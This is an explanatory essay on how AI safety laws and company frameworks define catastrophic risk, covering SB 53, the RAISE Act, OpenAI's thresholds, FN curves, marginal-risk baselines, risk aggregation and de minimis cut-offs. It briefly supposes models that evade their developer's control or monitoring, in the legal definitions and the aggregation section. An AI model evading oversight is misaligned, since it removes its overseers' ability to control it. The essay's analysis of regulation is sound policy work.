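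California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers companies that train the largest AI models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the law's definition of catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage or losses. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has had the same wording since an amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. Both laws make large developers publish how they assess and manage such risks, but the definition gives no figure for how likely a catastrophe may be.

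Companies also write their own definitions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its plan for handling dangerous abilities in its models, addresses "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The highest casualty figure comes from an MIT-led survey of AI experts, which TechTarget reports defined a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in economic losses, or comparable harm to society.

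| Definition | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | 1 death or permanent total disability | $10 million | $10 million |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |
| MIT-led survey | More than a million deaths | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |

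The last column divides the dollar amount by the number of people. OpenAI gives no exact numbers, so its entry uses $200 billion and 2,000 people, which gives $100 million per person. Other readings of OpenAI's wording give between about $22 million and $450 million.

### A price for each casualty?

Economists have a standard measure for comparing deaths with money, called the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value is $10 million. US agencies have in recent years used values somewhat above that. The ratio in the military standard is close to the agencies' values. The ratio in the state laws is higher, and the real gap is wider than it looks, because serious injuries to 50 people are enough to meet the laws' threshold. OpenAI's ratio is nearly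 ten times the official value, and the survey's is about a hundredth of it.

Because the survey's ratio is so low, an event would nearly always meet the money trigger first, and the figure of a million deaths would hardly matter. An event that killed half a million people, for example, would meet the money trigger if it caused losses of just $200,000 per death, which it very probably would. When the experts gave their probabilities of catastrophe, they may have been thinking partly of very expensive events that kill few people.

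People who draft these definitions can fairly reply that they never set an exchange rate between people and money. A rule that applies to "50 people or $1 billion" has two separate triggers, and its drafters may have picked each number because it was large and round. The history of SB 53 supports them. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a draft with the same $1 billion but a trigger of more than 100 people, which implies $10 million per person. Legislators later halved the number of people and kept the $1 billion, which doubled the implied amount to $20 million, apparently unintentionally. The rule also doesn't add the two kinds of harm together, as it would if the drafters thought of them as equivalent. An incident that kills 45 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither trigger, although at $20 million per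 person the combined harm would be $1.8 billion.

This reply is weaker when both triggers lead to the same treatment. In the military standard, a "remote" chance of a death and a "remote" chance of losing a $10 million drone both get the risk level "serious". Suppose an official would accept a one-in-1,000 chance of losing the drone but only a one-in-100,000 chance of killing someone. The official can read the description of each hazard, but a limit on "catastrophic" mishaps that is strict enough for the death will also forbid the acceptable risk to the drone. Separate limits for deaths and money would solve this, but they require a method that assesses the two separately. The standard allows other definitions if they are formally approved and derived from its own tables.

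Inflation can change the ratio too. The 2012 edition of the military standard raised the dollar figures for each step. Deaths can't be adjusted for inflation, so each update to the dollar figures shifts the two triggers relative to each other, as does each year without one.

### Which harms the definition leaves out

Because the state laws count serious injuries and deaths equally, an incident that seriously injures 51 people meets the definition, but one that kills exactly 50 and injures nobody else does not. Any numerical boundary produces cases like this, but other exclusions are deliberate.

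The state laws define a catastrophe partly by the cause of the harm. A model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight. In the last case, its conduct must also amount to a cyberattack, or to what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition therefore does not seem to cover a cyberattack that destroys $5 billion of property if a criminal gang closely directs the model, because people supervised the model. It also does not seem to cover a model error that causes two airliners to collide, because accidents are not on the list.

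The thresholds also differ in the kind of loss they count. OpenAI counts economic damage in general, so a blackout that costs businesses $300 billion in lost output would qualify. The state laws count property damage or loss, which might exclude most of that sum.

Some of these limits came out of negotiation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes that the bill's supporters accepted "to address opposition concerns". The changes narrowed several definitions and exempted falls in share prices, lawful activity of the federal government, and risks from information already public in much the same form. The law also requires California's Department of Technology to carry out a yearly review, in which it can recommend new definitions of the models and companies covered. The review does not extend to the definition of catastrophic risk,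 so the legislature cannot expect regular advice on how many deaths make a catastrophe.

The words "a single incident" may exclude more harm than any of these exemptions, because they determine how these laws add up harm across incidents. If a model gave expert help with 100 separate chemical attacks that each killed 40 people, 4,000 people would die without any one attack meeting the definition. One attack that killed 51 would meet it. The wording also leaves out both harm that builds up gradually and a thousand separate thefts of $2 million each.

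There are good reasons for the clause. Hundreds of millions of people use the largest AI models, and over enough time any technology used that widely will contribute to 50 deaths. Without the clause, nearly every large model might count as a catastrophic risk, and the definition would no longer distinguish among them. It is also easier to establish what part a model played in one attack than in thousands of small harms. But applying the clause requires deciding where an incident ends, and SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" but not "incident" on its own. If a self-spreading program does $3 million in damage to each of 500 companies in a week, the total is $1.5 billion, and whether this is a catastrophe depends on whether someone counts one incident or 500.

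### Above the top line

None of these definitions sets a maximum severity, so they have the same problem as the earlier factory example, where no single limit suits both an accident that kills 50 people and one that kills everybody. In the state laws, the top category runs from 51 casualties to eight billion, a range of about 160 million to one.

The military standard loses more information when an event is very unlikely. It calls an event "improbable" when the chance is generally below one in a million. In that row of its matrix, catastrophic, critical and marginal mishaps are all medium risks. Marginal mishaps include an injury that makes someone miss a single day of work, so that injury would get the same rating as a death or the destruction of a city.

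A top severity category with no upper limit causes few problems in the setting the standard was written for. The worst mishap with most military equipment is the loss of a ship or an ammunition depot, and the officials who accept the risk know roughly what that would involve. If few outcomes are far worse than the category's minimum, there is little need to distinguish among them. AI developers have said that they face a much wider range of outcomes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the 2023 version, defined catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill "many individuals". It included existential risk, which usually means human extinction or something comparably final, so the same label covered both an extremely costly cyberattack and the end of humanity.

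SB 53 allows thresholds with several tiers, and a company could report separately on the risks of 50 deaths, 50,000 and 50 million, but it doesn't have to. If it published only one probability for "catastrophic risk", readers couldn't tell whether it had mostly small disasters in mind or very large ones.

### A low line or many steps

The main argument for a low, simple line is that people can apply it. A court can count 51 casualties, and a developer can work out in advance whether a scenario would qualify. A ten-step scale would give lawyers more boundaries to dispute. Small disasters are also likely to come before large ones, so a low line lets regulators learn from them while the damage is still limited. SB 53 sets an even lower line for some reports. For example, if a developer loses control of a model and this causes a single bodily injury, the company has to tell the state's Office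 of Emergency Services within 15 days.

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says that its safeguards also address many smaller harms, and that it sets a high threshold for catastrophe so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. A company that has to treat a possible 50 deaths the same way as a possible 50 million may spend too much on the first or too little on the second.

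Since May 2026, OpenAI has used two thresholds for catastrophic risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. OpenAI notes there that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. An attack that killed 500 people would exceed the first framework's threshold but not the second's.

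The lower severity line seems to have had little effect on how capable a model must be before OpenAI acts. Both documents use capability thresholds, which describe AI abilities that trigger safeguards or a halt. In both, one threshold for biological and chemical weapons is meaningful help that would let a novice create a known threat, and the next includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. The wording is almost the same, although the severity definition starts at 50 deaths in one document and at thousands in the other. This may be reasonable, because an ability that would let a novice kill 60 people with a pathogen might also let one kill 6,000. But it suggests that a severity definition can have less effect on where a company sets its capability thresholds than on which kinds of risk get thresholds at all.

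The usual alternative to a single threshold is a graded scale. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, discuss one that sorts AI incidents by type of harm and then gives each a severity level. The levels are generally logarithmic, so each covers harms several times as large as the one below. Raman and colleagues think such a scale could help set uniform standards for different kinds of risk and help assessors handle uncertainty, but they do not recommend a standardised scale and are not yet confident in any single framework. They want regulators to state explicitly which levels of severity society will accept, and researchers and civil society to help judge the severity of harms that develop more slowly. To leave a margin of safety, they would set the limit at about the "substantial" level, before harm becomes "severe".

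A scale whose steps are ten times apart needs only ten steps to run from a single death to the whole human population, and each step can have its own limit. If the limit is one in 1,000 a year for events that kill 10 to 100 people, an official could make it ten times stricter with each further step, which treats a disaster ten times larger as ten times worse. An official who thinks very large disasters are worse than their death tolls suggest could make it 100 times stricter with each step. If a single top category instead covers every event with 50 or more deaths, one limit applies to all of them and the official can make neither choice.

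A graded scale still contains value judgments. Whoever designs it has to decide which harms belong on the same step, and the scores given to the steps can put more weight on rare disasters or on common ones, as the AI risk matrix in the previous section showed. But the scale lets the person who sets the acceptable level treat 50 deaths and extinction differently without rewriting the method.

### Harms that nobody counts in deaths or dollars

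Adding steps to a scale does not help with harms that the scale doesn't measure. If a government used an AI model to track its critics, or a company's model rejected job applicants because of their race, millions of people might suffer an injustice without anyone dying, and a scale based on casualties and property would record none of it. Raman and colleagues define intolerable risk more broadly, to include severe harm to human rights, inequality and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". They argue that thresholds should also cover small harms that compound over time.

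In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, Maynard (2026) argues that companies' definitions of risk leave no one responsible for some harms. He compared safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He identified four filters that a risk must pass before a company includes it in its own framework: whether the company can measure it, whether it is severe enough, whether anyone can audit it, and how much managing it would disadvantage the company against competitors. He calls the risks that fail "orphans". He finds that companies describe harmful manipulation fluently where the law requires them to disclose it, but omit it from most of the frameworks they write for themselves.

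Maynard's main example is persuasion, meaning the use of models to change what people believe. In its December 2023 framework, OpenAI rated persuasion on a scale from low to critical, like the other risks it tracked. It dropped the category from the April 2025 version. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying through its terms of service, and monitor released models for violations. In May 2026 the subject returned in the Frontier Governance Framework as "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and interference in elections. Maynard sees little evidence that the risk itself had suddenly grown, and thinks instead that regulators had begun to influence the list.

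The timing fits his argument, but severity alone can't explain why the framework stopped tracking persuasion. The 2023 version tracked it while using nearly the same dollar figure, hundreds of billions. The 2025 version made the casualty figure more definite, but it also required that a tracked risk be measurable and that its harm be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A campaign that erodes trust in elections over ten years would be unlikely to meet those requirements, even if everyone agreed that it was severe.

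OpenAI argues, reasonably, that monitoring after release suits manipulation better than tests beforehand. A test can show whether a model writes persuasive messages, but influence operations depend on who sends them and to how many people. The company calls its approach "exploratory", and the new framework has no table of tiers for manipulation like the ones for cyberattacks and weapons. The law required OpenAI to name the risk, but the company still hasn't published a level at which it would act.

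Lowering the acceptable level of risk would not make developers address harms that the method doesn't measure. If a method measures only deaths and property damage, a manipulated election has a severity of zero. A regulator could then cut the permitted chance of a catastrophe from one in 10,000 to one in a billion, and developers would have to do far more about biological weapons but nothing more about elections.

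A scale can include such harms by giving them their own steps, based for example on the number of people whose rights a system violates. A draft European standard addresses fundamental rights in an annex. The survey uses the phrase "comparable societal harm", so each expert has to judge what is comparable. But many people think others may not override a right, however large the benefit or low the probability, and they would object to any scale that trades it against property damage. For them, the better model is a ban, which doesn't require anyone to decide how many violations equal a death. Raman and colleagues point to the practices that the European Union's AI Act prohibits, and suggest that regulators could also bar models from particular uses in fields such as healthcare or lending when risk estimates are very uncertain.

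## How does the way harms are added up change what is tolerable?

After deciding which harms to count, assessors can add them up in several ways. In one invented example, a company employs 1,000 divers, and two of them die each year in separate accidents. In another, a railway carries toxic gas past towns with two million residents, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak that would kill 2,000 of them. The leak could happen anywhere along the line, so every resident faces the same danger.

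| | Diving company | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 2 | 2 |
| Yearly chance of death for each person exposed | 1 in 500 | 1 in a million |
| Deaths in the worst accident | 1 | 2,000 |

Diving and the railway are equally bad when measured by expected deaths. Diving is 2,000 times worse when measured by individual risk, the chance that a particular person dies. The railway is worse when measured by societal risk, the chance that a single accident kills many people.

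Regulators often limit both individual and societal risk. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), does so in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). As a guideline, HSE treats a yearly risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. It also considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The diving company breaks only the individual limit, while the railway easily meets that limit but exceeds the societal one by a factor of five.

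An official who saw only expected deaths could not reach these verdicts with any limit, because every limit would pass both activities or fail both. According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, regulators want two measures because limits on individual risk prevent a few people from bearing a disproportionate share of the danger, while limits on societal risk keep down the number of large accidents.

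### FN curves and their slopes

A risk matrix rates each accident separately, so the ratings can depend on how finely assessors divide up the possibilities. In the chemical company's matrix from earlier, an explosion that kills 30 people and has a 1 in 200 chance each year is yellow. If the assessors list it as ten different explosions, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance, all ten are green.

An FN curve avoids this by adding up the frequencies of all the possible accidents at a site. For each number N, it shows how many accidents per year assessors expect to kill N or more people. If a plant is expected to have an accident that kills ten people once every 100 years and one that kills 100 people once every 1,000 years, the curve is at 0.011 a year for ten or more deaths and 0.001 a year for 100 or more. Splitting the accidents into narrower scenarios doesn't change the curve.

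The regulator draws a criterion line on the same graph, and the plant is tolerable if its curve never rises above the line. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the deaths or the frequency by ten. The line's height sets how often the regulator will tolerate an accident of a given size, and its slope sets how much rarer a larger accident must be. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, and with a slope of −2 it must be 100 times rarer.

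HSE published one point on the line but not its slope. That point goes back to a study of industrial installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed the study's reports, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk to people living nearby was just tolerable. The table extends the line from that point in both directions, and each entry is the highest yearly frequency the line would allow.

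| Deaths in one accident | Slope of −1 | Slope of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |

For a million deaths, the two slopes differ by a factor of 20,000. Using the criterion at this scale goes far beyond its purpose. HSE says that it applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush at a sports ground, and the decisions at Canvey Island were not about how to treat a million deaths. Still, the calculation shows that two regulators who agree about an accident with 50 deaths can disagree widely about a catastrophe if they have chosen different slopes.

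The slope expresses how averse the regulator is to large accidents. Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that a single possible accident carries the same expected loss wherever it falls on a line with a slope of −1. Fifty deaths at 1 in 5,000 and a million deaths at 1 in 100 million both come to 0.01 expected deaths a year. TU Delft therefore calls this slope "risk neutral" and a slope of −2 "risk averse". On a line with the steeper slope through the same 50-death point, the million-death accident may carry only 0.0000005 expected deaths a year, so each death in it counts 20,000 times as much as a death in the accident that kills 50. Supporters of the steeper slope argue that the public minds 1,000 deaths in one explosion more than 1,000 separate deaths on the roads.

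If the two lines cross at 50 deaths, the steeper one is stricter for larger accidents but more lenient for smaller ones, allowing accidents with five deaths ten times as often. Raising or lowering a line can't substitute for changing its slope, because it changes the limit by the same factor for accidents of every size. To match the steeper line's limit for a million deaths while keeping a slope of −1, a regulator would have to make the whole line 20,000 times stricter, and an accident with 50 deaths would then be tolerable only once in 100 million years.

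The Dutch government chose the steeper slope for industrial sites. According to TU Delft, its line allowed accidents with N or more deaths at a yearly frequency of up to 0.001 divided by N squared. That is 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000. For 50 deaths the limit was 1 in 2.5 million, 500 times stricter than the British figure. Yet the same government weighted flood deaths differently. Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, observes that the cost-benefit analyses for Dutch flood defences valued deaths linearly, so 1,000 deaths in one flood counted ten times as much as 100.

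Neither country applied its criterion as a strict limit. LPVL's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a note from a Dutch network of safety specialists, describes the Dutch line as an orientation value with no hard legal force, which left municipalities some freedom. It reports that an evaluation found that FN curves poorly matched how administrators and citizens think about risk. The national government therefore decided to replace the old assessment with "attention areas", zones around a hazardous activity in which a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Handreiking externe veiligheid artikel 7.18* (2024) still uses the old value to test some new developments. In Britain, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major hazard sites, says that HSE's policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks.

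Ale (2005) compared the two countries in *Tolerable or Acceptable* and found that levels of risk and the use of land around hazardous sites ended up very similar despite the different criteria. This seems to count against the importance of slopes, but individual risk limits may help explain it. Both countries also use these limits to decide where people may build houses, and the limits are within a factor of ten of each other. A regulator can accept an extreme slope if other rules do most to limit the risk, but an AI rule that relied on the line alone would lack that protection.

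### Two tolerable plants that fail together

In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argue that criterion lines of any slope are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions.

The unreasonable conclusions arise because the test depends only on the point where a plant's curve comes closest to the line or rises furthest above it. Suppose the line allows accidents with N or more deaths 1/N times a year, so accidents with ten or more deaths may happen once in ten years and those with 100 or more once in 100 years. (These rates are unrealistically high, but they keep the arithmetic simple.) One plant has only accidents that kill exactly ten people, and it has 0.11 of them a year. It fails, because the line allows 0.10. Another plant has accidents that kill one, ten, 100 or 1,000 people, and it passes because its curve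 touches the line at all four sizes without rising above it. Yet it kills 3.7 people a year on average, compared with 1.1 at the plant that fails.

The charge of inconsistency concerns combining two plants. Evans and Verlander hold that if each plant is just tolerable, the pair should be just tolerable too, and that if each is intolerable, the pair should also be intolerable. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives a counterexample using the same line. One plant has an accident with ten deaths once in ten years, and the other has an accident with 100 deaths once in 100 years. Each plant's curve just touches the line, so each plant is just tolerable. If assessors treat the plants as one system and double the allowance, the system is allowed 0.20 accidents a year with ten or more deaths but has only 0.11, which is 55% of its allowance.

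So the owner could let both plants become 50% more dangerous. Each would then fail on its own, but the pair would pass, using about 83% of the joint allowance. If the regulator instead didn't double the allowance for the pair, the original plants would have 0.11 accidents a year against a limit of 0.10, so they would be tolerable separately but intolerable together. Either way, the verdict depends on whether the assessors treat the plants as one system or two, even though nothing has changed at the plants.

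Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a rule that minimises expected disutility. Assessors would score each accident for how bad it is, multiply the score by the accident's frequency and add up the results. If the score is the number of deaths, each plant in the counterexample totals 1 a year and the pair totals 2. If the score is the number of deaths squared, the plants total 10 and 100, and the pair totals 110. The overall total is the same however the assessors group the plants. This removes the inconsistency, but someone still has to make a value judgment about whether to square the deaths.

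One advantage of a criterion line over a limit on the total is that a plant cannot make up for a higher chance of disaster by preventing many small accidents. The limit on very large accidents applies however good the plant's everyday record is. HSE admits that the technique has drawbacks but considers it helpful "if used sensibly", and it describes its criteria as guidelines to interpret with common sense. The inconsistency matters less when officials use the line to choose plants for closer review than when they use it to make the final decision.

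### Per model, per developer or per industry

Because boundaries matter so much, any limit needs a defined scope. HSE applies its limit of 1 in 5,000 to a "single major industrial activity", which can be all of one company's chemical units at one location, a whole cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. In the Netherlands, according to LPVL, assessors calculated societal risk for pipelines and transport routes per kilometre. If both countries used the same limit, the Dutch method would allow a 100-kilometre pipeline with evenly spread risk to be 100 times as dangerous as HSE's method would.

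For AI, the unit could be a model, a developer or the whole industry. Suppose that five developers each run four models, and that a rule allows each unit a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. If every unit uses its full allowance and the risks are independent, the choice of unit changes the total like this:

| Unit that gets the allowance | Number of units | Yearly chance of at least one catastrophe |
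|---|---|---|
| The industry | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Each developer | 5 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Each model | 20 | About 1 in 500 |

Over ten years, the per-model rule would allow about a 1 in 50 chance of catastrophe. If the risks are not independent, for example because all twenty models share a flaw, catastrophes would tend to happen in the same years. Fewer years would have any, but those years would be worse, and the expected number of catastrophes would be the same.

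A regulator can undo this choice by changing the limit, as long as it knows the number of units. To hold the industry to 1 in 10,000 with twenty models, it would allow each model 1 in 200,000. If developers then released another twenty, it would have to halve that allowance, and models that had already passed might fail. A single developer can't make this correction, because it doesn't control how many models its competitors release. It also isn't always obvious what counts as a model, since a large update could be treated as a new model or as the old one. If every new model gets an allowance for its whole time in service, a company that replaces its model twice a year can use two allowances a year.

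Wider use of a technology can increase the total harm even when the risk from each use stays the same. TU Delft gives the example of a car that has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing someone through a technical fault. If 1,000 people buy it, the fault kills one person in a century on average. If ten million people buy it, the fault kills 100 people a year on average, although each driver is as safe as before. A limit on the risk from each car therefore doesn't limit total deaths, and the same problem applies to a limit on the risk from each conversation with an AI model.

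An alternative is to set a national limit for an activity and divide it among the places where the activity happens. TU Delft describes a method of this kind that a Dutch advisory committee developed for flood defences. It limits the expected deaths per year plus three times the standard deviation, a measure of how much the toll varies from year to year. Adding the standard deviation makes large accidents count for more. A 1 in 100 chance of one death and a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100 deaths both come to 0.01 expected deaths, but their standard deviations are about 0.1 and 1, so the total for the larger accident is almost ten times higher. With certain assumptions, including 1,000 sites, the method reproduces the Dutch line for chemical plants. With 2,000 sites, each site's line would have to be half as high.

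Dividing a total also requires a judgment about how much each party gets. Jongejan argues that pressing for uniform societal limits confuses equity with efficiency. He would ideally set different limits where the cost of reducing risk is well above or below average. On that view, an AI developer that could make its models safer at little expense should get a smaller risk allowance than its competitors. That developer would probably object that the rule penalized it for being good at safety. Jongejan says his recommendations rest on an ethic that considers only outcomes, so someone who cares about treating companies equally could reject them without disputing his facts.

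### What a model adds

Many AI developers measure marginal risk, the difference between the risk with their model and the risk in some baseline situation. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with most mature safety-critical industries, which estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and compare it with a limit set in advance. They find that developers use different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models.

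Whether a model's added risk is tolerable can depend on the baseline. Suppose that without AI the chance of a certain kind of catastrophic attack would be 1 in 10,000 a year, and that each new generation of models raises the chance by 10% over the previous generation. By the tenth generation, the chance is about 2.6 in 10,000. Under a rule that no model may add more than 1 in 10,000, the tenth generation passes if the baseline is the ninth generation, because it adds only about 0.24 in 10,000. It fails if the baseline is a world without AI, because the increase is then about 1.6 in 10,000.

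| Baseline for the tenth model | Risk the model adds per year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The world without AI | 1.6 in 10,000 | Fail |
| The company's previous model | 0.24 in 10,000 | Pass |
| A competitor's equally capable model, already released | None | Pass |

A company that compared each model with its predecessor would not reach the limit until the 26th generation. By then the yearly chance of an attack would be about 1 in 900, more than ten times what it was without AI. Ziosi and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" objection, a name they take from Alaga and Chen (2025). If the baseline moves up with each release, total risk can grow across the industry without anyone detecting it. They add that comparisons with competitors may make the problem worse and give a false sense of safety.

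Tightening the limit would slow the growth but not stop it, because developers could use any allowance above zero again at the next release. An allowance of zero would stop it, and European transport regulation has a similar rule. Ziosi and colleagues describe this principle, called GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), as requiring a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. If each new railway signalling system has to be at least as safe as the best one in use, the standard can only stay the same or improve.

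GAMAB suits transport because a new signalling system usually replaces an old one and does the same job. People often keep using older AI models after a new one is released, and the new one may do things that no earlier system could. Even if each model were as safe as the one before, twice as many models could mean twice the risk. GAMAB is also based on the assumption that the existing system is safe enough. Anyone who applied it to AI would be accepting today's level of risk without having to say whether it was acceptable.

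One argument for limiting marginal risk rather than total risk is that a developer can answer only for the risk it adds. It doesn't control terrorists, foreign governments or other companies, and it can't remove dangers that would exist without it. A limit on total risk could also block a model that makes people safer. If the chance of a catastrophic attack were already 1 in 1,000 a year, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would rule out even a model that helped defenders cut that chance to 1 in 2,000.

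Established safety rules are consistent with much of this argument. HSE notes that people face a background risk of death of about one in a hundred a year, averaged over a lifetime, and its limits in effect apply only to the risk a chemical plant adds to that. But the added risk is measured against a world without the plant, so the owner can't subtract the risk that last year's plant posed, or argue that a new plant adds nothing because a competitor has built an equally dangerous one next door.

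Comparisons with competitors can also leave a risk out of every company's report. Suppose two companies have released equally capable models, and either one alone would raise the chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. Withdrawing one model would not lower the risk, since attackers would use the other. Both companies can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, although the two models together have tripled the chance of an attack. That figure is correct for each company's own decision, but someone else, such as a regulator, would have to compare the whole industry with a fixed baseline. No limit on the marginal risk that each company reports could replace that comparison.

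### Combining different kinds of risk

An AI model can pose several kinds of risk, and someone has to combine them into one decision about whether to release it. Standards call this step risk aggregation. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks tend to judge each risk separately, and often have no method for combining them or leave it implicit. It is unclear, for example, whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

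Suppose assessors express each risk as a share of its own limit, so that anything above 100% is too high, and compare two models.

| Risk | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 90% | 110% |
| Biological weapons | 90% | 10% |
| Loss of control | 90% | 10% |
| Manipulation | 90% | 10% |
| Total | 360% | 140% |

Model A passes and Model B fails if every risk has to meet its own limit, but the verdicts are reversed if the only requirement is that the total not exceed 200%. The official can't reproduce that reversal by making all the separate limits equally stricter or looser, because Model B's largest risk would still exceed Model A's. Like a criterion line, the separate test depends only on the worst value.

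With separate limits, the total permitted risk also depends on how many categories the framework has. If "biological and chemical weapons" is one category with an allowance of 1 in 10,000 a year, splitting it into two categories that each keep that allowance roughly doubles the permitted risk. Anyone who notices this can easily correct it by halving the two limits.

Adding the risks up requires weights. Ziosi and colleagues mention a weighted sum as a relatively simple method, along with more elaborate ones that account for how risks interact. Interactions could matter a great deal for AI, because a model that is good at hacking becomes more dangerous if it can also evade its developer's monitoring. Judging the two abilities separately, or just adding their risks, could understate the combined risk. Another established principle, known as "globally at least equivalent", allows one risk to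 increase if risks elsewhere fall by at least as much. A developer could use it to argue that a model's help in defending computer networks makes up for some extra biological risk.

That argument depends on how much weight stolen data is given relative to epidemics, and the people who gain from better network security may not be the ones who would die in an epidemic. Ziosi and colleagues warn that economic losses, physical harm, the erosion of trust and violations of rights may seem impossible to measure on one scale, and that assessors can quantify some of them much better than others. HSE faced a milder version of this problem even when comparing only deaths, and noted that there was no generally agreed weight for a death from a dreaded cause such as cancer.

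## What happens to catastrophes judged very unlikely?

Under most methods, assessors drop some scenarios because they seem too unlikely to matter, which leaves those scenarios out when the risks are combined. The simplest way is to set a probability cut-off and ignore any scenario below it. Lawyers and philosophers call a risk below the cut-off "de minimis", after a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

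A cut-off differs from an acceptable level of risk, though the two can look alike. HSE, for example, regards a yearly risk of death of about one in a million as "broadly acceptable". To use that figure, an assessor estimates a given person's risk of death from each hazard at a plant, adds up these risks and compares the total with the limit. A cut-off of one in a million applies to each scenario before the assessor adds up the risks. Any scenario below it counts as zero, however many such scenarios there are and however many people each would kill.

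### The case for a cut-off

Assessors have limited time. If they studied every unlikely event, such as a meteorite hitting a chlorine tank or three pumps failing on the day of an earthquake, they would never get to more likely hazards such as corroded pipes.

A cut-off also avoids a problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Suppose someone claims that a new vaccine has a one in a million billion chance of preventing 100 billion billion future lives. The expected loss is 100,000 lives, which is more than most real hazards threaten. Nobody can prove that the probability is lower, and even if somebody did, the person making the claim could raise the number of future lives. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an article on how societies should respond to warnings of disaster, discusses the worry that a principle that takes tiny probabilities seriously would prohibit almost anything if the claimed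 harm is big enough. With a cut-off, the assessor can ignore the claim about the vaccine without arguing over how many lives are at stake.

### What a cut-off can hide

The philosopher Martin Peterson distinguished three versions of the principle in *What Is a De Minimis Risk?* (2002) and found problems with all of them. An assessor might ignore a risk because its probability is below a fixed number, because science could not detect the harm, or because the risk is no higher than the natural rate of the same harm. But undetectable harm can still be serious. If a chemical caused 100 extra cancers a year in a country that already has 400,000, no study would detect them. And an artificial pandemic is not acceptable just because natural ones are equally likely.

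A fixed cut-off also has the same splitting problem as the risk matrix, and here splitting a risk can remove it from the assessment entirely. Suppose a laboratory accident has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic, and the cut-off is one in a million. If the assessors list the accident as one scenario, it stays in the assessment. If they list it separately for each of 20 equally likely pathogens, each scenario has a chance of 1 in two million, and the method drops them all. The most careful assessors are the most likely to do this, because detailed analysis produces narrower scenarios.

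Setting a stricter acceptable level can't then correct the result, because a risk counted as zero passes any limit. The official could lower the cut-off to one in ten million, but if assessors split the risk into 200 scenarios instead of 20, each would still fall below it. Grouping scenarios by outcome before applying the cut-off works better, much as an FN curve adds up all the accidents above a given size.

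Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that this kind of repair leads to a dilemma. If assessors apply the cut-off to each risk separately, they may ignore even a certain death, because a person who is sure to die from one of two million equally likely causes faces only a 1 in 2 million risk from each. If assessors apply the cut-off to the total risk instead, they must first estimate all the tiny risks, so the cut-off saves them no work and people with limited time and information cannot use it.

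Their other objection concerns comparisons. In one of their examples, a risk analyst must rank playground paints by health risk. Suppose two paints are identical except that one has a tiny extra chance of making a child seriously ill. If that chance falls below the cut-off, the method rates the paints as equally good, although the paint without the extra risk is never worse and might be better. The cut-off discards information that the analyst already has and could use without extra effort.

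Aven and Seif replied that the de minimis principle is useful for handling risk in practice. Stefánsson and Lundgren answered in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022) that it causes problems whether assessors apply it to single risks or to all risks together. The two sides are partly discussing different things. A rule for deciding what to investigate next has to ignore some risks, and it can be a good rule for that purpose even if it would be a bad definition of which risks matter. The problem arises when assessors stop investigating a scenario and then treat it as impossible in their report.

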